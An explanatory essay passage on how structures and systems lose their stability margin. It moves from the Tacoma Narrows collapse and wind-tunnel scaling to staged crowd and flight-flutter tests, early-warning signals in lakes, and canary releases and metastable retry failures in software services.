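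At 42 mph such a vortex would cross the 39 ft deck in about two and a half seconds, half of one full twisting cycle. While the vortex is over the upwind half, that half is rising, so the vortex's pull adds energy to the motion. The vortex reaches the centre line as the deck reaches its greatest tilt. The deck then turns back, and the downwind half rises with the vortex above it, so the pull adds energy again. When the upwind edge falls, a vortex under the deck adds energy in the same way. If the crossing takes exactly one full cycle, the energy gained and lost cancel out, and if it takes slightly longer, the vortex slows the deck.

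Larsen's simulations also support one of Farquharson's remedies, putting holes in the girders. The holes made it harder for vortices to form and raised the critical wind speed several times over. But Green and Unruh found that Larsen's model does not reproduce the measured damping at high wind speeds.

### Why resonance does not explain the collapse

The New York Times attributed the collapse to resonance two days later, and physics textbooks went on to repeat this explanation. The engineers Billah and Scanlan rejected it in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks* (1991). Resonance needs an outside force that repeats at the bridge's own frequency, and according to Green and Unruh, Billah and Scanlan complained that the textbooks were vague about what this force was.

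Gusts do not come at regular intervals. The only plausible candidate was the row of vortices that any blunt object sheds in a steady wind, alternately from its upper and lower edges. Their frequency is

$$f=\frac{S\,U}{d}$$

where $U$ is the wind speed, $d$ is the depth of the deck and $S$, the Strouhal number, depends on its shape. Nicese, Marra and colleagues (2025), in *VIV mechanisms of a non-streamlined bridge deck equipped with traffic barriers*, list 0.11 for Tacoma. With a depth of 8 ft and a wind of 42 mph, or 61.6 ft per second, $f$ is about 0.85 Hz. Green and Unruh give 1 Hz. The deck twisted once every five seconds, or at 0.2 Hz, so these vortices came four or five times too often. They would have matched the twist in a wind of about 10 mph.

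Olson, Wolf and Hook (2015) found in *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* that the usual video versions of the famous film run 50 per cent too fast because technicians assumed the wrong camera speed. The video shows a twist every three and a third seconds, while Farquharson's stopwatch gave five. Both timings give a frequency far from that of the vortices.

Resonance fades once the wind is too fast to match the bridge's frequency, whereas the amplification in flutter, as Billah and Scanlan describe it, keeps increasing with wind speed.

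Resonance did play a part in the earlier up-and-down motion. Borri, Bartoli and colleagues (2013), in *The long way from Teddington (1963) to Cambridge (2013)*, class that motion as vortex-induced vibration. It starts when vortices shed from the deck at one of the bridge's natural frequencies. The deck's motion then keeps the vortices shedding at that frequency over a limited range of wind speeds, and the size of the motion is usually limited too. MIT OpenCourseWare notes that, before the collapse, engineers had correctly judged the vertical motion to be self-limiting. They could not tell from four months of watching it how close the deck was to twisting.

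### Why the bridge stood at 50 mph and fell at 42

During the autumn, the bridge had stayed steady in winds of more than 50 mph. Half an hour before the twisting began, engineers measured 42 mph near the east end. MIT OpenCourseWare puts the critical speed at about 40 mph. If that had been the limit all along, the earlier storms should have started the twisting, provided they blew from a similar direction.

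Larsen's model makes the bridge's earlier survival even more puzzling. In the limiting case, a vortex crosses the deck in exactly one twisting cycle. This happens when the wind speed times the period, divided by the deck's width, is between 3.6 and 4.0. For a deck 39 ft wide and a period of five seconds, the wind speed is 19 to 21 mph. The bridge's own damping would raise this somewhat, but a deck free to twist every five seconds should have been in danger in quite ordinary winds.

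Most likely, something at the middle of the span had prevented this slow twist and gave way that morning. The federal board that investigated the collapse linked the change of motion to a metal band that fastened the north cable to the deck there. Once the band slipped, it divided the cable into two unequal lengths, and the deck could twist much more easily. Irwin, Stoyanoff and colleagues, in *Tacoma Narrows 50 years later*, describe diagonal stays that engineers had added at mid-span to hold the cables and deck together. They treat it as speculation that one or more of the stays broke loose.

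The wind may also explain part of the difference. Fishermen near the west end reported much stronger wind than the engineers measured in the east. Flutter also depends on the part of the wind that blows straight across the deck, so a 50 mph wind at 45 degrees to the bridge counts as only 35 mph.

Having survived stronger winds does not show that a bridge is safe if its critical wind speed has since fallen. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge had survived earlier, stronger storms with the band tight. If the slipped band caused the failure, it did so by lowering the critical wind speed until a weaker wind could exceed it.

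Experts still do not agree on every part of the explanation, according to WSDOT. The mathematician Joseph McKenna and his colleagues argued that the hangers went slack as the deck rose, which could let the bridge jump from small movements to very large ones. Green and Unruh object that Farquharson walked onto the twisting deck and reported that the hangers were not slack. They add that McKenna assumes a regular force from the wind without explaining its source. Few engineers now doubt the negative damping, but the band's role and the exact behaviour of the vortices are less certain.

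### A 3 mph wind in the tunnel

Farquharson's whole-bridge model twisted as the real bridge later did, even though one of its force ratios was far from the real bridge's. Gravity acting on the cables gives a suspension bridge much of its stiffness, so a model of the whole bridge has to match the Froude number. At a scale of 1:200, the wind in the tunnel must therefore be $\sqrt{200}$, or about 14, times slower than at the real bridge.

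| | Bridge | 1:200 model |
|---|---|---|
| Width of deck | 39 ft | 2.3 in |
| Depth of girders | 8 ft | 0.5 in |
| Wind speed | 42 mph | 3 mph |
| Time for one twist | 5 s | 0.35 s |
| Froude number | Same | Same |
| Reynolds number, from deck width | 15 million | 5,300 |

The Reynolds number is too small by a factor of $200\times\sqrt{200}$, or about 2,800. Matching it instead would take a wind of 8,400 mph, eleven times the speed of sound. (WSDOT also gives the model's length as 54 ft, which for a bridge about a mile long implies a scale nearer 1:100. The tunnel wind would then be about 4 mph and the Reynolds number 1,000 times too small.)

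The mismatch in Reynolds number had little effect on the results because the girders had sharp edges. Air cannot follow a sharp corner, so it separates there on both the model and the bridge, and the vortices start in the same place. *Framework for a simulation-based aerodynamic shape optimization of bridge decks* (2022) notes that bridge decks are blunt enough for the flow to separate even at fairly low Reynolds numbers. On a rounded or streamlined deck, viscosity affects where the flow separates, so the vortices may form in a different place on the model than on the bridge.

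This is a practical concern because many long bridges built since the 1960s have nearly streamlined steel boxes for decks. In *Investigation of vortex response of a twin box bridge section*, Larsen, Savage and colleagues (2008) tested such a deck at three Reynolds numbers, with and without guide vanes (small plates that steer the air around a corner), to find the conditions in which a model gives a reliable result for the vanes. A vane one metre wide is only 2 cm wide on a 1:50 model.

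Routine model tests are still run at Reynolds numbers far below those of real bridges. *Experimental Investigation of Skew Wind Effects on Vortex-Induced Vibration* (2025) reports tests of a 1:60 closed-box model at Reynolds numbers of 10,000 to 20,000. A real deck 3 m deep in an 8 m/s wind has a Reynolds number of about 1.6 million.

Irwin and colleagues show how engineers now divide the work between section models and models of the whole bridge. When Washington State planned a second bridge beside the one that had replaced the original, they first tested section models of both decks at 1:50. These models were too large for the wind tunnel to reproduce the full range of gusts, and only one deck could move at a time. Irwin and colleagues then built models of both whole bridges at 1:211, a scale chosen so that they could use standard piano wire for the cables.

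The engineers also had to measure the existing bridge. Its owners wanted to close the air vents in the deck, but closing them on the model lowered the wind speed at which it fluttered. The change would still be safe if the real deck's natural twisting frequency was high enough. The engineers closed the road at night, swung a 1.3-tonne weight from a forklift to set the bridge moving, and measured a frequency of 0.33 Hz, which was sufficient.

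### When the real bridge differs from the model

The streamlined deck of the Storebælt suspension bridge in Denmark began to move up and down in 1998 while workers were finishing it. *How Do Water Filled Traffic Barriers Shake a Suspension Bridge?* (Qu, Yue and colleagues, 2022) gives movements of 30 to 50 cm in winds of only 5 to 10 m/s. Wind tunnel tests at the design stage had shown this vibration, and *Storebælt suspension bridge* (Larsen, Esdahl and colleagues, 2000) reports that measurements on the bridge agreed well with those tests. The small model of the deck therefore gave a good prediction despite its low Reynolds number. The vibration was harmless to the structure but could have disturbed drivers, so engineers added guide vanes.

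On the Second Severn Crossing, between England and Wales, the model was less helpful. Borri and colleagues report frequent vertical vibrations that the tunnel tests had not led anyone to expect, because the finished bridge had less damping than assumed and the wind on site had different turbulence. How far a deck vibrates depends on its mass and damping as well as its shape:

$$Sc=\frac{4\pi m\zeta}{\rho B D}$$

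This ratio is the Scruton number, where $m$ is the mass per metre of deck, $\zeta$ is the damping ratio, $\rho$ is the density of air, and $B$ and $D$ are the deck's width and depth. A designer has to estimate the damping before the bridge is built. If the real damping is half the value used in the test, the Scruton number is also halved, and the bridge can vibrate much more strongly than the model did.

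The Humen bridge in southern China opened in 1997 and, according to Nicese and colleagues, had no significant vortex vibration before 5 May 2020. Workers replacing its hangers had placed water-filled plastic barriers along both sides of the road, which changed the bridge's shape. The barriers were 1.2 m high on a deck 3 m deep. In a wind that Newsgd (2020) reported as about 8 m/s, the deck began to rise and fall. The measured peak was 12 per cent of the deck's depth, or about 36 cm.

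Removing the barriers did not stop the vibration. In *A fast on-site measure-analyze-suppress response*, Zhao, Cui and colleagues (2022) conclude that the barriers caused the first large vibration, and that a smaller one continued because the bridge's damping had decreased. They reduced the smaller vibration by fixing strips to the handrails to disturb the flow. In *Vortex-Induced Vibration Performance and Mechanism Analysis of a Suspension Bridge*, Lang, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that it is still unclear how barriers set off such vibrations.

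Even a perfectly accurate wind tunnel test of the original deck would not have shown how the deck would behave with barriers on it. Testing a section model with the barriers would have been cheap, but someone first had to recognize that adding a row of plastic barriers changed the bridge's aerodynamics.

Tests on a fixed model can also overestimate the wind speed at which a bridge deck starts to vibrate. Nicese and colleagues tested a boxy deck with large traffic barriers and found that it could start to vibrate at a much lower wind speed than the Strouhal number of the stationary deck predicted. The response also changed greatly when the wind came from up to 3 degrees above or below horizontal. An engineer who measured only a fixed model in a level wind would have expected less vibration.

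### Do proven designs fail once engineers enlarge them far enough?

Paul Sibly argued in a 1977 doctoral thesis, and in a paper with his supervisor A. C. Walker the same year, that the Tacoma collapse fit a pattern. Engineers develop a successful type of bridge and keep building larger versions. An effect that hardly matters in the early bridges becomes more important with size, until it causes a collapse. By then the designers have forgotten why the early rules worked and where they stop being valid.

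Sibly and Walker examined 143 accidents, according to Brady, and found a pattern in the failures of the Dee Bridge (1847), the Tay Bridge (1879), the Quebec Bridge (1907), Tacoma Narrows (1940) and several box-girder bridges around 1970. These failures occurred about 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker suggested that this might be how long it takes for one generation of engineers to lose touch with the next, but offered the timing only as a point for discussion.

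Wind had wrecked light suspension bridges since 1818, and the Brighton Chain Pier in England twisted apart in 1836. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, added stiff trusses and diagonal stays because he knew of such failures. These worked so well that later engineers stopped worrying about wind and gradually left them out. Wind had already shaken several new suspension bridges before Moisseiff's Tacoma Narrows Bridge was built, so engineers also had recent warnings.

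The evidence from the other cases is more mixed. Henry Petroski, an engineering professor who promoted the theory, writes in American Scientist (2004) that engineers of the day had experience with spans as long as any in the Tay Bridge. The official inquiry blamed weak bracing and called the bridge badly built and badly maintained. The chief engineer of the Quebec Bridge never visited the site. Scaling up may have contributed, but careless work could have brought down either bridge without any new kind of behaviour.

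Five episodes are also very few, and Sibly and Walker picked them out after the collapses. Someone who can choose from 143 accidents may well find a series with regular gaps. To show that enlarging a proven design is dangerous, Sibly and Walker would have needed to count the designs that engineers enlarged without trouble.

In 1993 Petroski used the pattern to predict that the next failure, around 2000, would probably be of a cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables attached to the towers. None collapsed in the way he expected. He then argued that two footbridges, the London Millennium Bridge and the Passerelle Solférino in Paris, had fulfilled the prediction instead. Neither collapsed, and the Millennium Bridge was not unusually long for a footbridge. When a road bridge in Minneapolis collapsed in 2007, he told Discover that the year "might still be in the range", although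 he later excluded that case because undersized steel plates had caused it. His theory is hard to prove wrong if a different type of bridge, a sway without a collapse and a date seven years late can all count as fitting it.

The Paris bridge is still a useful example of a test aimed at the wrong effect. Before it opened, 150 people danced on it to a beat meant to reveal any dynamic weakness. The dancers pushed at a rhythm someone else had chosen, so they tested for resonance. The bridge swayed on its opening day, when people were walking on it.

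The 30-year cycle is too weak to plan by, but engineers can use the argument behind it to check each new design. They can compare the design's main ratios with those of earlier bridges and ask which neglected effects grow as those ratios change. The drawings alone would have shown that Tacoma's deck weighed less than a fifth as much per foot as the George Washington Bridge's and was less than half as wide relative to its span. The older bridge's good behaviour in wind was therefore poor evidence of how such a light, narrow bridge would behave.

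## Raising the load in steps and measuring the margin left

Comparing a new bridge with older ones can tell engineers which effects to worry about, but not how close the finished bridge is to becoming unstable. To find that out, they can load the bridge in steps and measure at each step how fast it recovers from a small push. From the trend, they can estimate the margin, which is how much more load the bridge can take before it becomes unstable. The Millennium Bridge showed that it is not enough to check only that a bridge still works.

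### An invented footbridge with 40 people on it

Suppose engineers test a new footbridge that sways once a second. They shake it with a machine, stop the machine and record how the sway dies away. They do this with the bridge empty, then with 20 people walking on it, then with 40, and measure damping ratios of 0.75, 0.55 and 0.35 per cent.

Each walker has removed 0.01 percentage points of damping. At that rate, another 35 walkers, for a total of 75, would reduce the remaining 0.35 to zero.

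| Walkers | Damping ratio | Time for a small sway to halve | Sway in a steady random wind, compared with the empty bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75% | 15 s | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0.55% | 20 s | 1.2 |
| 40 | 0.35% | 32 s | 1.5 |
| 60 (predicted) | 0.15% | 74 s | 2.2 |
| 70 (predicted) | 0.05% | 221 s | 3.9 |

The last column follows from an energy balance. If random gusts supply energy at a constant average rate $P$, the sway settles at the size where damping removes energy equally fast:

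$$C\,\overline{(x')^2}=P\quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{typical sway}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\sqrt{C}}$$

With 40 walkers, the typical sway is $\sqrt{0.75/0.35}$, or 1.46, times its size on the empty bridge. A sway of 2 mm would grow to about 3 mm, which few people would notice, although more than half the damping is gone.

Small errors in the readings can shift the estimate a good deal. If the third reading were 0.40 per cent, the best-fitting line would reach zero at 85 walkers, and if it were 0.30 per cent, the line would reach zero at 67. The engineers should therefore treat 75 as a guide to the next step. They might go to 55 walkers, measure again and extrapolate over a shorter distance.

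Low and Burnton point out that the swaying depends on the damping at very small movements, before much of the friction in a structure comes into play. A hard push can bring in that extra friction and make the margin look larger than it is.

### The crowd test on the Pedro e Inês footbridge

Engineers used a stepwise crowd test on the Pedro e Inês footbridge in Coimbra, Portugal, where calculations at the design stage had already indicated that walkers could make the deck sway sideways. Jiménez-Alonso, Sáez and colleagues (2018), in *A Crowd-Structure Interaction Model to Analyze the Lateral Lock-in Phenomenon on Footbridges*, give its first sideways mode as 0.91 Hz, with a damping ratio of 0.55 per cent. The testers had groups of different sizes walk across and recorded the highest sideways acceleration at mid-span. The sixfold rise between 73 and 145 people, mentioned earlier, began at about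 75. (It is a coincidence that the invented bridge has the same critical number.)

According to *Studies for controlling human-induced vibration of the Pedro e Ines footbridge, Portugal*, the number of people needed to set off the swaying agreed with the formula from the Millennium Bridge. This result is useful support for the formula because it comes from a different bridge. The engineers ran the test before installing tuned mass dampers and used the results to help design the damping system.

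A graph of acceleration shows the critical number of walkers only after the crowd has exceeded it. Damping measurements could have indicated it earlier. If each walker removes the same amount of damping, the damping ratio would have been about 0.40 per cent with 20 people and 0.26 per cent with 40, and a line through those values reaches zero at 75 people.

Jiménez-Alonso and colleagues also simulated the test with groups of 15 to 85 people, and their results matched the measured accelerations fairly well. They assumed, following a French standard, that walkers fall into step with the bridge once its acceleration exceeds 0.15 m/s², provided their pace is already within 10 per cent of the bridge's frequency. This assumption builds a sudden change into the model, so the match is weak evidence that people really fell into step.

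An acceleration limit is also a poor measure of the margin. A gust could push a stable bridge past 0.15 m/s², and an unstable bridge may still be below that because its sway has only just begun to grow.

### How pilots test for flutter

Aircraft engineers have measured margins in this way since the 1930s, because above a critical speed, air flowing over a wing or tail can feed energy into its vibration. Kehoe (1995) writes in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* that pilots at first flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it stayed stable. In 1935 the German engineer Von Schlippe ran the first formal test. He used a rotating unbalanced weight to shake the aircraft at its natural frequencies at increasing airspeeds, and plotted the size of the vibration against airspeed.

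When a machine shakes a structure at its natural frequency, the vibration is inversely proportional to the damping. On the invented footbridge, this vibration would more than double as the number of walkers rose from 0 to 40, while the sway from random wind would grow by less than half. Shaking a structure with a machine therefore gives a clearer warning than waiting for gusts.

The method worked on several German aircraft until a Junkers JU90 fluttered and crashed during tests in 1938. Kehoe gives weak shaking equipment and poor recording as probable causes. American engineers tried the method on a Cessna AT-8 in 1941, and their graph showed that they had narrowly avoided destroying the aircraft.

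In the modern version, the pilot holds a steady speed while small vanes or the control surfaces shake the aircraft over a range of frequencies. Engineers on the ground calculate the damping of each vibration mode, extend the trend to the next planned speed and decide whether the pilot may continue. The F-14 fighter needed 489 of these sweeps to clear its basic range of speeds and altitudes.

Kehoe describes two cases in which the trend gave good warning. On a KC-135 fitted with winglets (small upright surfaces at the wingtips), the damping fell gradually as two modes at 2.6 and 3.0 Hz began to interact, and the engineers stopped in time. On an F-16 carrying a certain load of missiles and fuel tanks, the vibration stayed limited in size, so pilots could safely fly to the point of zero damping, which a straight line through the earlier readings had predicted closely.

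Other tests missed the problem because the disturbance was too weak. In one test in the 1950s, sharp rudder movements produced no flutter at one speed, but small rockets set it off at a speed 5 knots lower. In 1986 a Transavia PL12/T-400 passed a test that relied on control movements and ordinary turbulence. On a later flight in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom shook violently.

Kehoe considers the acceleration from one test speed to the next the most dangerous part. Engineers are then watching the raw signals, without calculated damping to rely on. He warns that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and doubts that the usual method would predict such a sudden change early enough.

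### Using two modes instead of one

Damping often gives little warning because many forms of flutter involve two modes, usually one in which the wing bends and one in which it twists. As speed rises, their frequencies move closer together, while the damping of the mode that will fail may hardly change until late. In 1964 Norman Zimmerman and Jason Weissenburger proposed a flutter margin that combines both frequencies and both rates of decay. Their formula simplifies to

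$$F=\beta_1\beta_2\left[\frac{(\omega_2^2-\omega_1^2)^2}{(\beta_1+\beta_2)^2}+2(\omega_1^2+\omega_2^2)+(\beta_1+\beta_2)^2\right]$$

Here $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$ are the frequencies of the two modes in radians per second, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the rates at which their vibrations die away. $F$ is positive while both modes are stable and reaches zero when the vibration in either mode stops dying away.

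Suppose that at low speed the frequencies are 30 and 60 and the decay rates are 1 and 2 per second, which makes $F$ about 1.64 million. At a higher speed the frequencies are 33 and 52 and the decay rates are 1 and 5, which makes $F$ about 0.40 million. The flutter margin has fallen by three quarters, but the first mode's decay rate has not changed, so an engineer watching only that mode's damping would see almost no warning.

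In *Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model*, Bennett (1982) found that the flutter margin $F$ fell nearly in a straight line as the pressure of the airflow increased, which made it easier to extrapolate than damping. But calculating $F$ requires accurate measurements of both modes, and the second often has so much damping that its vibration is hard to detect. In one case, a simpler version that used only the frequencies gave a flutter pressure that was 30 per cent too high.

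Few flight tests can check such predictions, because pilots normally stop before flutter starts. Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, could check them because NASA had flown a small wing until it broke at about 460 knots. The wing was 1.5 ft long and weighed 2.66 lb, and an F-15 carried it through 21 test points on four flights. At each point, engineers recorded 30 seconds of turbulence and 60 seconds of deliberate shaking.

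The wing's damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots. The force of the air grows with the square of speed, so by then the wing was carrying 58 per cent of the load at which it fluttered. The four methods that relied only on flight data gave scattered predictions, and sometimes none, below 350 knots, but converged on the correct flutter speed above it.

A fifth method combined the measurements with a theoretical model and an allowance for the model's errors. It gave a reasonable, cautious estimate from the first few test points, but the estimate did not improve as the wing approached flutter. Lind suggests relying on the model at low speeds and on the measurements at high speeds. The same approach is sensible for other staged tests, since the early readings may contain no trend to extrapolate.

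### Slower recovery in lakes and other systems

Ecologists and climate scientists look for the same loss of margin in systems that nobody designed. Many such systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change, an effect known as critical slowing down. Let $y$ be a small displacement from the resting state, $\lambda$ the recovery rate and $s$ the strength of random disturbances $\xi(t)$:

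$$y'=-\lambda y+s\,\xi(t)$$

Without new disturbances, $y$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$. With them, it fluctuates, and two properties of the fluctuations depend on $\lambda$:

$$\text{variance}=\frac{s^2}{2\lambda},\qquad \text{autocorrelation}=e^{-\lambda\,\Delta t}$$

Variance measures how widely the values spread, and autocorrelation measures how closely each value resembles the one a time $\Delta t$ earlier. If the recovery rate falls from 1 to 0.25 per day, the variance quadruples and the autocorrelation from one day to the next rises from 0.37 to 0.78. Researchers can therefore look for slower recovery in an ordinary record of a lake or a climate, without disturbing the system.

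Estimating where the change will happen is harder, because the recovery rate need not fall in a straight line. In one common type of sudden change, the resting state itself disappears. A simple equation for it is

$$x'=m-x^2$$

where $m$ is the margin. The system rests at $x=\sqrt m$ and recovers from small disturbances at the rate $\lambda=2\sqrt m$. When $m$ falls below zero, there is nowhere left to rest.

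If such a system also fails at a load of 75, its recovery rate at loads of 0, 20 and 40 would be 100, 86 and 68 per cent of its original value. A straight line through the last two readings reaches zero at about 119, far beyond the true limit. Squaring the readings first gives 100, 73 and 47 per cent, which lie on a straight line that reaches zero at 75. Someone who measures only how much recovery has slowed can tell that the margin is shrinking, but needs to know the mechanism to work out how much is left.

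*Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011) reports an experiment in which researchers gradually added top predators to a whole lake over three years to destabilise its food web, and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signals appeared more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This is better evidence than an old record of a collapse, because the researchers caused the change and had a comparison lake. But they tested only one lake, and a signal that comes before the change is complete may still come too late to prevent it.

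### Warnings found in hindsight

Historical records have the same weakness as Sibly and Walker's list of bridge failures, because researchers usually choose them after a collapse. Suppose 10 of 1,000 lakes are approaching a sudden change, and the variance rises beforehand in 9 of them and by chance in a tenth of the other 990. A researcher who studies only the 10 that changed will find that the signal worked nine times out of ten, but someone who monitors all 1,000 will get 108 warnings, 99 of them false.

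A run of random disturbances can make a system collapse even if its margin has stayed the same. Just before the collapse, its record will contain a long movement in one direction, which raises both the variance and the autocorrelation. If researchers select records because they end in collapse, they will find apparent warnings even where recovery never slowed.

A staged test largely avoids both problems. The testers choose the load, apply a push of known size and decide beforehand what they will measure. They can also remove the load and check whether the recovery rate returns to its earlier value. If it doesn't, something other than the load has changed.

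### When the trend gives no warning

Testing a system with a small disturbance can't reveal a response that only a larger one triggers. The German solar inverters didn't react to the grid's frequency until it reached 50.2 Hz, so testing how the grid recovered from a change of 0.01 Hz would have revealed nothing about them, however many there were.

Testers can also watch the wrong mode, as engineers did at Tacoma. Suppose the invented footbridge has a second mode that starts with a damping ratio of 1.2 per cent and loses 0.02 percentage points per walker. With 40 people on the bridge, its damping ratio is still 0.40 per cent, higher than the first mode's 0.35, but it will reach zero at 60 walkers, before the first mode does at 75. Belykh and colleagues list a real bridge, the Luiz I in Portugal, where either of two sideways modes could become unstable independently.

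The size and duration of the steps also matter. Going straight from 40 walkers to 80 would take the invented bridge past its limit with no reading in between. Steps that are too brief also cause errors, because recovery takes longer as the margin shrinks. A sway on the empty bridge shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 50 seconds, but with 60 walkers it would take four minutes. If the testers allow one minute at every step, their readings will be least reliable near the limit, where they need them most.

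Finally, some systems do not recover when the load comes off. A swaying footbridge settles once people walk off it, but a fluttering wing may break before the pilot can slow down, a lake that has turned cloudy may stay cloudy after the pollution falls, and some overloaded software stays overloaded after the extra requests stop. Testers of such a system have to stop well short of the limit and extrapolate, unless they can make the system safer during the test. Sodja, Roizner and colleagues did this with a wing section in a wind tunnel. They first found its flutter point by raising the wind speed until the vibration grew out of control. They then stabilised the wing section and identified the same point from measurements taken while it remained stable. The two results agreed closely.

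## Releasing software to part of its users first

Software companies can limit the damage from a faulty new version by giving it to a few users first. The usual method is the canary release, named after the birds that coal miners carried to detect poisonous gas. Engineers send a few per cent of the traffic to the new version (the canary) and the rest to the old one (the control). They withdraw the canary if it does clearly worse than the control, and otherwise give it more traffic until it has replaced the old version.

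Google's chapter *Canarying Releases* describes a software version that fails 20 per cent of requests. If this version receives 5 per cent of the traffic, only 1 per cent of all requests fail. Engineers could easily miss such a small rise among ordinary errors, so they have to count errors separately for each version. A program can then stop the release when the two versions' error rates differ too much.

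Google advises engineers to judge the canary by a few measures of problems that users would notice, mainly failed requests and slow replies. The old and new versions should run at the same time. Otherwise, a new version released on a Monday would look different from Sunday's old one simply because people use the service differently at weekends. The measures also have to fit the length of the trial. If a canary runs for half an hour and engineers judge it by errors per hour, they may blame it for errors that happened before it started.

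Most incidents at Google begin with a new program or a changed configuration, so it is worth releasing changes to some users first. In Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services.

### When both versions use the same database

A canary release is good at finding faults that affect individual requests, such as a page that crashes whenever someone opens it. It is much worse at finding faults that depend on the total load, because the new version accounts for only a few per cent of that load. Google warns that performance problems typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary released at a quiet time of day will probably miss them. The canary may also share databases and networks with the control, the servers still running the old version.

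Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests a second and its database can answer 1,500 queries a second. The old version makes one query per request, but the new one makes two. If a share $f$ of the traffic goes to the new version, the database receives

$$1000(1-f)+2000f=1000(1+f)$$

queries a second. At 5 per cent that is 1,050, well within its capacity. At 50 per cent it is 1,500, and at full release it is 2,000, which the database cannot answer.

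Comparing the two versions would give little warning even as the database neared its limit, because both wait for the same database and slow down together. Google therefore recommends checking the canary against fixed standards as well as against the control. Counting queries per request gives an earlier warning. The canary makes two queries per request and the control makes one, a difference that is visible when the release is at 5 per cent. Multiplying the canary's count by the full traffic shows that the database is too small. The same kind of check would have caught the problem with the solar inverters.

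### How retries keep a service overloaded

Some services can carry their normal load for months and then fail to recover from a fault that lasts a few seconds. Bronson and colleagues named this kind of failure metastable in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (2021). A temporary fault overloads the system, and the overload creates enough extra work to sustain itself after the fault has passed. Brooker (2021) thinks the paper overstates how new the idea is, since control engineers and operations researchers have long known about similar problems.

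Retries are the most common cause. Suppose a service can handle 1,000 requests a second, and each client, such as a phone app, retries up to twice if it gets no reply within one second. If 600 new requests arrive each second, the service normally answers them immediately and could handle 400 more.

Now the service stops for ten seconds. Every request fails, so each client makes three attempts, and the rate soon rises from 600 attempts a second to 1,800. By the end of the stop, 16,200 attempts are waiting. The service starts again at full speed, but it works through the queue in order and is 16 seconds behind, so the clients it answers have already given up. It answers almost no requests in time, so clients keep retrying and the queue grows by 800 attempts every second.

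With 300 new requests a second, the same stop would cause no lasting harm. Even if every attempt failed, only 900 requests a second would arrive, including retries, and the queue would shrink by 100 a second. After a little over a minute, replies would start to reach clients in time and the retries would stop.

The dividing line is where three attempts per request exactly fill the service:

$$L_{\text{stable}}=\frac{1000}{3}\approx 333\text{ requests a second}$$

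| New requests per second | Attempts per second if all fail | After a ten-second stop |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 900 | The queue shrinks and the service recovers |
| 333 | 1,000 | The queue stays about the same |
| 600 | 1,800 | The queue grows by 800 a second |
| 900 | 2,700 | The queue grows by 1,700 a second |

Above 333 requests a second, the service is vulnerable, but it doesn't fail after every fault. At 600 requests a second, it would recover from a half-second stop because replies would still arrive within a second. A 1.5-second stop would be enough to keep it overloaded.

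A canary release could make this problem worse. Suppose the old version of the app never retried and the new one retries twice. If 1 per cent of attempts fail at random, the old version loses one request in a hundred and the new one loses one in a million, so the canary looks far better than the control. With 5 per cent of users on the new version, even a total failure would produce only 660 attempts a second, and the service would recover. Once more than a third of users have the new version, such a failure could produce more than 1,000 attempts a second. There is no visible change when the release passes that point, and the service may run well for months until the next fault.

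### What past failures have in common

*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) covers 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, most of them from public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of those in the public reports. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade were metastable, and one failure at IBM lasted more than three days. The researchers searched for severe outages and used their judgement where reports were vague, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common such failures are among all faults.

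Companies often run their services in the vulnerable range on purpose because it is cheaper. Huang and colleagues describe a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Its owner adds a cache, a fast store of recent answers. The cache handles 90 per cent of requests, so the service can accept 3,000 a second. If the cache fails, all 3,000 go to the database. Most of them time out, and the answers that would refill the cache never arrive. Charapko (2024) argues in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that some systems cannot avoid the vulnerable range.

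One of the 22 failures began while Twitter was testing a mature service by sending it peak load on a busy day. The service's success rate started to fall, and it was still falling after engineers had cut the load twice, to more than 20 per cent below a level the service had handled earlier without trouble. Further cuts stopped the fall, but the rate stayed below its target until they restarted the service. The queue of waiting jobs had filled the memory, so the program spent more time clearing memory and less time on jobs, which made the queue longer still. The service had passed regular stress tests before, but those tests had not shown that it would recover from every overload.

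The researchers could reproduce metastable failures on a few small machines, because the failures depend on the load relative to capacity and the rules for retrying. In one experiment, they reduced the processing power of a database's main machine for ten seconds. The database recovered from a 78 per cent cut but not from an 80 per cent cut. It did recover from an 80 per cent cut when the cut lasted nine seconds, or when the load was about 30 per cent lower. A tester who tries only one fault of one length may therefore narrowly miss the failure.

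### Two cloud outages in 2025

Google's report on its cloud outage of 12 June 2025 describes a fault that a gradual release had missed. Engineers had added code to the program that checks whether each request is allowed, and released it region by region. The faulty part ran only when the program read a certain kind of policy record, and no such record appeared during the release. When someone later added one with blank fields, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds and the program crashed everywhere. Including more users in the release would not have exposed the fault unless one of them had used such a record.

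Region size mattered more in the recovery. Smaller regions came back first after engineers switched off the faulty code. In some larger regions, so many copies of the program restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. The copies weren't programmed to wait a random time before trying again, so engineers had to slow the restarts by hand.

Amazon's outage in northern Virginia in October 2025 followed a similar course. According to the company's summary, two automatic processes interfered with each other and left the address record for DynamoDB, a widely used database, empty. Engineers restored the record, but the system that manages Amazon's rental servers had meanwhile lost its regular contact with many of them. It had so many servers to reconnect that attempts timed out before they finished and had to be queued again. Engineers broke the cycle by limiting the incoming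 work and restarting parts of the system. The same fault could have emptied the record in a region of any size, but with few servers the system would probably have restored contact before the attempts timed out.

### Bugs that need hundreds of machines

A canary release also doesn't change the number of machines, so it can't reveal what will happen when a cluster grows. The Cassandra database had a series of such faults. Leesatapornwongsa and colleagues reproduced three of them on clusters of 32, 64, 128 and 256 nodes. Two could not be observed at 128 nodes but caused thousands of false reports of dead machines at 256.

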